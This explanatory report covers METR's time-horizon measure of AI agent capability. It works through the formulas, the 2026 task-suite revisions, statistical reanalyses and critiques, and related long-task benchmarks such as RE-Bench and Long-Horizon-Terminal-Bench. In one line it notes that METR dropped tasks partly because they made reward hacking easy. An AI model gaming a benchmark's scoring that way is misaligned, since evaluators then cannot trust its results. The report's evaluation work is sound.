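An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR publishes both horizons, so a reader can work out $\beta$ and from it the predicted success rate at any length.

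### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and about 70 minutes for the 80% horizon. Rearranging the last formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(h/t_{80})} = \frac{\log 4}{\log(720/70)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.331} \approx 0.595.$$

For a four-hour task, the odds of success are (12/4)^0.595 ≈ 1.92, so the predicted success rate is 1.92/2.92, or about 66%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

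| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon still has a fair chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours, but it fails about one in five tasks that take a person an hour. These rates are averages over tasks of the same length, so the agent may solve one 12-hour task every time and never solve another.

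METR does not publish a 99% horizon. The formula would give about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, which seems implausible for a model that can often do a day's programming. At such short lengths, a few broken tasks or a small change in the method could greatly alter the result. To measure it properly, METR would need many more very short tasks, and reliable human times for them would be difficult to get.

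### Why the 80% horizon can stand still

Two models can have nearly the same 80% horizon but very different 50% horizons. The table gives METR's estimates for three models on the 2025 tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for GPT-5 and o3, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is calculated from the other two.

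| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, because its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The formula predicts 43% success for Opus 4.5 and 27% for GPT-5 on an eight-hour task, and 88% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5 on a ten-minute task. By this measure, Opus 4.5, the newer model, improved on GPT-5 at long tasks but hardly at all at short ones, where the remaining failures may have had less to do with length.

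Someone who needs dependable work would therefore have learned little from the headline figure in this case. But METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run, and the 80% figure soon rose again. It was about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, on a revised set of tasks, and about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

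### From two seconds to five hours

METR published its first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. It put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, up from about two seconds for GPT-2 six years earlier. That 1,500-fold increase is between ten and eleven doublings in 72 months, or one about every seven months. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate.

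In the published version, Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better logical reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the longer tasks. METR's typical example is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The researchers also saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024, and later releases gave this some support. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from having too few long tasks.

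METR obtains these intervals by resampling. It draws a random selection of its tasks and runs, with some included more than once and others left out, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains most of the resulting horizons. The interval is wide if dropping two or three difficult tasks changes the estimated horizon a lot.

### The January 2026 suite

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, mainly to get better measurements on long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and updated the descriptions or human times of another 53. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or made reward hacking easy.

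The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest were estimates. The larger set still made the results more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

METR tested 14 of its 33 earlier models again. The table gives the horizons of six of them in minutes, with the interval for each new estimate:

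| Model | 2025 suite | 2026 suite | Interval on the 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours and 18 minutes to more than three and a half hours, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals, which were wide. A horizon is therefore meaningful only together with the task suite used to measure it, and comparing GPT-5's old figure with a later model's new one would exaggerate the progress between them.

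Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper:

| Period | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both columns. The other rows matter more for the recent pace. A doubling time of $D$ days multiplies the horizon by $2^{365/D}$ in a year, which is about 3.6 for 196 days, 7 for 131 days and 17 for 89 days. A forecast for the end of 2027 depends heavily on which period the forecaster believes is typical.

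The last row also has the least data, covering about two years and a small number of models, and METR published no interval for it. Even so, both suites show faster growth in the more recent periods. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the doubling times fairly robust and the horizons less so.

### Where the suite ran out of hard tasks

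Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a week after the new suite and was already too strong for it. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein warned that the group really meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

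To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its horizon.

A hypothetical model that succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in its test, illustrates the difficulty. Its odds of success at that length are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so its horizon is 16 × 1.5^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 24 hours if β is 1, 31 hours if β is 0.6, and 44 hours if β is 0.4, even though the result on the longest tasks is the same. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the curve is at shorter lengths, which is weak evidence of how the model would do on a 40-hour task.

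METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned on that page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely. But the two models attempted the same tasks, so some of the uncertainty affects both in the same way, which makes their ranking more reliable than the overlap suggests. The size of the gap between them is less certain. Lee concluded in April that no one could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact, and the result for Mythos Preview did not settle the question.

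The published list also omits some recent models. When Mythos Preview was the latest addition, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. It warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it can't test all of them.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR extended the scale with new tasks, some of which would take a person up to 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models about abilities that could speed up AI research. The 50% horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months).

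This is about 110 days, which lies between January's estimates for growth since 2024 and growth since 2023. The interval includes both estimates, so the update doesn't show that progress had sped up or slowed since the winter. The original doubling time of seven months is well outside the interval, so growth remained much faster than that. At the central estimate, horizons grow tenfold a year, and the interval runs from about 5 times to more than 50 times.

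Length also doesn't fully measure difficulty. When two tasks took people equally long, models did somewhat worse on the costlier one. The original formula can't represent this because it predicts the same success rate for all tasks of the same length.

Few of the long tasks had formal human timings, so the top of the scale relies mostly on estimates of how long people would need. The January suite had the same weakness at eight hours. Formal timings are hard to get because METR would have to pay several skilled people for weeks to time one 200-hour task, and some of them would probably fail.

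The update also added more open-ended work. Models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities to estimate that the most powerful models available in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam, who reports the estimate, explains such conversions using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points, so a model that scores ten points higher would be expected to have four times the horizon.

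The conversion assumes that this relationship holds for models beyond those used to establish it. It may not if, for instance, new models improve more at mathematics than at long software projects. Naam considers such estimates far too high as a guide to real research work. The estimate of 30 to 40 hours therefore needs a label if it appears on the same chart as METR's measurements.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

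**The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs.** An agent that finishes a 12-hour task usually does so in much less than 12 hours. METR says this is because models write faster, often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and need to look up fewer things. An agent could also run for days without having a long time horizon if it spent most of that time stuck.

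A 12-hour time horizon applies to METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, rather than to all work that takes people 12 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving cars and the use of computers through a screen. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

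Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes several differences that the researchers themselves list:

- A program can score every task automatically, which limits how open-ended the work can be and how much it depends on sensible value judgments.
- The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
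- Very few tasks punish a mistake severely.

Witkin thinks these and other faults make the horizon almost useless for judging whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. The measurements are still informative, since a model that can do eight-hour programming tasks is clearly more useful than one that fails at ten-minute tasks. But the differences probably all make METR's tasks easier for an agent than ordinary work of the same length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* provides some direct evidence of this, because agents did worse on the suite's "messier" tasks, which were more like real work.

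The choice of grader also has a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on METR's 2025 suite. On SWE-bench Verified, its horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' standard. Each figure is specific to a set of tasks and a standard of success, so none of them is the model's true horizon.

**METR's task lengths are the times of newcomers to the project**, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If the same ratios held for a 12-hour task, a maintainer would need between 40 minutes and 2 hours and 24 minutes. The ratios come from a small set of problems in one repository, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how an agent can have a horizon of one and a half working days and save an expert much less time.

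For the same reason, METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job with an eight-hour day. Work in most jobs depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the organisation and cooperation with other people. An employee with a year in the job can draw on all of this for the next task, but METR designs its tasks so that neither people nor agents need it.

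## How much the time-horizon figures depend on tasks, timings and curves

Reasonable changes to the analysis can cut a leading model's time horizon by a third or more, but they have much less effect on the doubling time. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon when METR examined its own method in a research note of March 2026. METR's main estimate of 12 hours is higher than most of the alternatives:

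| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, before METR corrected its curve fitting | About 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Same curve steepness for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
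| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### Too few long tasks

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and they also differ in subject and messiness. If the few tasks of a given length happen to suit a model, its horizon rises. The resulting intervals often run from half to twice the central estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

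Running an agent more often on the same tasks wouldn't make the time-horizon estimates much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60%. Adding more long tasks would help, but Lee calculates that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task once would cost at least $8,000.

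### Why failing an easy task can raise the score

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures strongly affect the fit because the fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the curve gave to the actual result. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a ten-second task and the agent fails, the penalty is $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$. That is ten times the penalty of 0.69 for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50%.

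A flatter curve reduces the penalty because it predicts less certain success on easy tasks. It also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours on which failures could lower the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

In one test, METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that β, the steepness of the curve, rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. The steeper curve predicts more successes on tasks of up to about five hours and fewer on longer ones. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite.

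The error METR corrected in March had a similar effect. METR's software had included an extra penalty for steep curves, which raised recent models' 50% horizons.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped predicted success at 99.5%, and another used a moving average, which assumes no particular curve shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

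METR compared curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting success on it from the remaining results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. With that curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 30% below the main estimate.

If every model's curve had the same steepness, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. This would also remove the contrast between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, whose 80% horizons were almost equal although their 50% horizons differed by a factor of two. Curves with a common steepness predict better, which suggests that some of the differences in steepness between models are noise.

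### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within about threefold of a task's true length. For the 29% of tasks whose lengths experts estimated instead, the range is fourfold. So a task timed once at six hours could really be two or eighteen hours long.

These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If ten tasks each really take eight hours, random errors might make one look like a three-hour task and another like a 20-hour task. A model that solves the second one gets credit for 20 hours of work. Underestimates lower the 80% horizon, because a long task mislabeled as short adds unexpected failures among the short tasks.

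METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. Limiting all task lengths to eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without any error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the method is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

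Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes tasks look too short. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR's note didn't make this correction, so its adjustment for random error may overstate how much the published horizons are inflated.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices, and changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. A systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon falls by half, and the ratios between models, and so the doubling time, stay the same.

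An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and time horizons would be growing faster than measured. For instance, if true length were proportional to $t^{1.25}$, where $t$ is the recorded time, a measured doubling time of five months would really be four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

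### Tasks that are already public

METR has published the instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks and asked that models not be trained on them. When METR left these tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. The difference came almost entirely from the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench. On four of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

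This jump more likely comes from a real strength in one kind of work than from memorization, and it is magnified because the suite has so few long tasks. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks.

The test may not have removed every task with a solution online. Witkin matched 35 families of HCAST tasks from the original suite to METR's records and found that 11 of them, nearly a third, had public solutions. By comparison, METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite, about 18%, as public.

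### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's chart plots task length on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* described the time people take on a task as strongly predictive of whether a model succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, confirmed this for the suite as a whole but found an important exception.

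They used item-response theory, a method developed for analysing exams that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that only the best students answer correctly is hard, however long it takes. Kwa and colleagues had avoided this more complicated calculation by setting each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it.

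Nguyen and Fithian instead let the results determine how human time relates to difficulty. In the simpler of their two models, the chance $p$ that an AI completes a task follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, $t$ is the human time and $f$ converts time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line. The reanalysis uses a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can be steep in one place and flat in another. The second model also allows individual tasks to be easier or harder for AI than their human times suggest.

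With results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Rapid growth in a model's horizon within the flat range is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

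On all 12 measures the researchers tried, the new statistical models predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than a logistic curve did. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes the earlier time-horizon figures more than the recent ones.

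Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability score, $\alpha$, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart thus seems to measure general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The researchers see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. This matters for METR's November 2026 update, which, according to Newsroom America, includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Another flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons grow quickly with little improvement in ability, while a steep one would make them grow slowly even if ability improved a lot.

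### Witkin on unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

Nguyen and Fithian take for granted that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful. Witkin disputes both.

The researchers who introduced the time horizon scored tasks of a minute or more on 16 kinds of messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. No model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

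Newer evidence also supports this criticism. Newsroom America reports that in one test in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 to 41 times as long as those from work inside OpenAI and Google.

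But the 30% figure comes from models released by early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A success rate on a fixed set of messy tasks would also saturate eventually, and would not show how long a task a model can do.

Witkin's other main criticism is that the people who supplied the times were too few and too unusual to represent software engineers in general. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mostly through the professional contacts of METR's employees. The original study used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task.

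Witkin also objects that METR paid the testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work. Bonuses partly offset this. Someone who earned $100 an hour on a task that took testers four hours on average would get $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn them $100 but could lose them the $400. A tester with no chance of being the fastest still had an incentive to work slowly.

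METR replies that its testers are skilled professionals, but accepts that its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. Witkin is therefore right that the hours shouldn't be taken literally, but goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. Errors that affect all the times equally don't change the trend, and the ability scores in the reanalysis, which depend mainly on which tasks each model solved, rose in almost the same pattern.

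### Marcus on the 50% line and the limits of software

The estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview led some commentators to say that the model had broken METR's chart. Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50% success, a low standard for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. The existing tasks would still be hard enough to test the model at a standard of 80% or 95%. Marcus also objects that there are no results at 95% or 99%.

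METR can't measure a 99% horizon accurately with its current tasks, but expects it to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but part of the criticism still holds, because users still don't know how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

However, the published gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons may be too wide. For Opus 4.6, the published horizons are about 12 hours and 70 minutes, or roughly ten to one. Under the common-steepness curve that predicted best in METR's tests, they are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, or roughly five to one.

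METR agrees with Marcus that the results apply mainly to software. The method may also fail in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success in METR's study of video understanding, and that another group found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. If agents are as likely to fail a ten-minute task in some field as a two-hour one, a time horizon is of little use as a measure of their ability in that field.

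Marcus's remaining objection is to extending the curve into the future, because something that doubles quickly at first, such as a baby's weight, will not keep doubling at that rate. METR compared several trends for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also sees no sign of slowing. This is good evidence about past growth, but it can't rule out a later slowdown.

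### People also fail at long tasks

A fixed 50% line can also make agents look worse than they are compared with people. METR's human testers failed more often as tasks got longer, and a logistic curve fitted to their results on the 2025 suite reaches 50% at 98 minutes. GPT-5's curve starts higher and falls more steeply:

| Task length | Human testers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
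| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but by these curves it succeeded more often than the human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. The task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one is an alternative horizon. For models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period.

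This measure depends heavily on how well the human testers did. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost parallel to theirs, so the two crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people had completed half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point would have been 36 minutes.

Such an improvement is plausible because METR's bonuses gave people a reason to abandon difficult tasks. The comparison is still a useful correction, since 50% success is not a human standard and people also fail to complete some long tasks. But it can't show whether agents are more reliable than people with a good reason to finish.

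### What holds and what doesn't

Time horizons on software tasks like METR's have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and none of these reanalyses overturns that. Large differences between models are also reliable. Even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, is several times the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier.

The exact number of hours is much less certain, especially for the newest models. The intervals for the leading models overlap so much that METR's data can't support a claim that one can do tasks twice as long as another. The 80% horizon depends less on the longest tasks, but the choice of curve alone can double it.

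## Hours-long terminal and research tasks scored by degree

METR's time horizon counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes nine-tenths of a long task scores the same as one that never starts. Other tests of hours-long work record how far the agent gets. On 46 command-line tasks in July 2026, the best of 17 models finished 28.3% of the tasks but earned about half the available credit. On AI research problems with a clear numerical score, the best model now outperforms human experts given the same computing time for experiments. Agents remain weaker at research work that a program can't score, such as designing a useful new test.

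### Forty-six jobs at the command line

The first edition of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has tasks in nine categories, from climate data and medical images to professional work and games. For many of the tasks, Li and colleagues built a complete software project and deliberately broke it. In one task, the agent must repair a program that measures flooding by comparing satellite images. In another, it plays chess against a superhuman opponent and earns points for surviving longer.

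An average run took 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes, and cost about $11 at list prices. The time limit was 90 minutes, but runs by one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes, while those by the other 16 models averaged 83.

One of the easier tasks puts the agent in the role of outside counsel on four legal matters. The agent has about 600 documents and must work through 70 stages, submitting answers that a program can check. If all stages carry equal weight, the pass mark of 0.95 requires at least 67 correct stages. Seven models each stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87, equivalent to 56 to 61 correct stages.

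The researchers set a relaxed pass mark of 0.95 rather than 1 because some checks award points by degree, for instance according to how closely an agent reproduces a published measurement. A nearly perfect solution can therefore fall slightly short of full marks. The lower mark doubles the average pass rate, from 3.2% to 6.4%. Grok 4.5, the best model, passes 28.3% of tasks at 0.95 and 19.6% at 1. Ten of the 17 models pass no tasks at 1. The stricter standard might suit legal work better, since a task with three wrong answers in 70 could still pass at 0.95, and those errors could be expensive for a client.

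Partial credit separates models that look alike when only passes count:

| Model | Tasks passed (0.95) | Average credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 28.3% | 0.51 | $10.95 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2.2% | 0.32 | $11.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2% | 0.27 | $25.77 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 0.25 | $9.94 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10 | $19.64 |

Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but came close on several, with a best score of 0.94. GPT-5.4 passed one task and cost more than twice as much per task as Grok 4.5. Across all models, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 50 passed.

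Scores were low partly by design. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on their draft tasks and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging. They kept 46 of 120 candidates. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would fail at ordinary command-line work, but it can still show which models get further.

The results are also from mid-2026, and the 17 models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Anthropic model. Scores from the second edition can't simply be added to the series, because that edition has more tasks and a longer time limit.

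### Out of time, or finished too soon

Most of the failed runs ended at the time limit. Li and colleagues classified 660 of the 732 failures:

| How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out while the agent was working | 518 | 79% |
| The agent stopped by itself | 124 | 19% |
| Technical error in the test software | 18 | 3% |

Most of the runs that timed out were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents could perform many individual steps correctly but couldn't turn them into a finished product in time. Some of these runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit.

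An agent that stops by itself has either misjudged its own work or given up. In 14 of the 124 early stops, the agent had already earned at least 0.75 and apparently believed it was done. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on a task to speed up a database program. Kimi K2.6's early stops averaged 0.11, which looks more like giving up. Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to judge whether it is done, because it can fix every fault that the visible examples reveal and still miss others.

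### RE-Bench: the same hours for people and agents

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has no human scores. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compared agents with human experts given the same number of hours. Its seven machine-learning problems include speeding up a training program and predicting good settings for a large model from experiments on small ones. The starting program scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and a better solution can score above 1.

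*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with a total of eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32.

The fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who spent two hours understanding the problem without yet improving the program scored zero. The 32-hour comparison counted the best of several shorter attempts, not one unbroken 32-hour attempt, so it measures how much people and agents gained from more attempts as well as from more time on each.

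Agents have since become much stronger on these problems. When METR uses them to measure time horizons, an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score that experts reach in about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score in all or most of its attempts on at least four of the seven problems.

These successes don't show whether Opus 4.6 would have beaten the experts' 32-hour result, because an agent counts as successful whether it barely reaches the eight-hour average or far exceeds it. Researchers need scores at many time budgets to find out whether people still overtake agents later on.

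### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed such a measure in July. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it improves something by exactly as much as people would for the same money. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. If $a(x)$ is the agent's improvement after spending $x$ dollars and $h(x)$ is the human improvement, the horizon is the positive budget $x^*$ at which

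$$a(x^*) = h(x^*).$$

The curves cross only if an agent's progress slows sooner than people's. METR explains this with a model of apple picking. An agent can quickly collect the apples within its reach, but running it again doesn't help much because it can reach only the same branches. People pick more slowly but can reach higher branches. This would explain why a company can't double an agent's gains by paying for a second run.

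If agents' progress no longer slowed sooner than people's, the curves would not cross and agents would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout advanced AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

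METR estimated the cost of the human work needed for further progress in two ways. In interviews, two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that had together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and discussions. Those estimates came to about 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low for the six records the contributors remembered, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

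Six agents then started from record 78, a program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR reran their programs and found that the gains were noise, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. Each 1% speed-up cost $2,500 when people did the work, so this horizon corresponds to a speed-up of 1.32%. By the end of the run, the model had saved about 1.5% of training time, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 saved about 1%. METR considers these gains small beside the whole project, which had taken people an estimated 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

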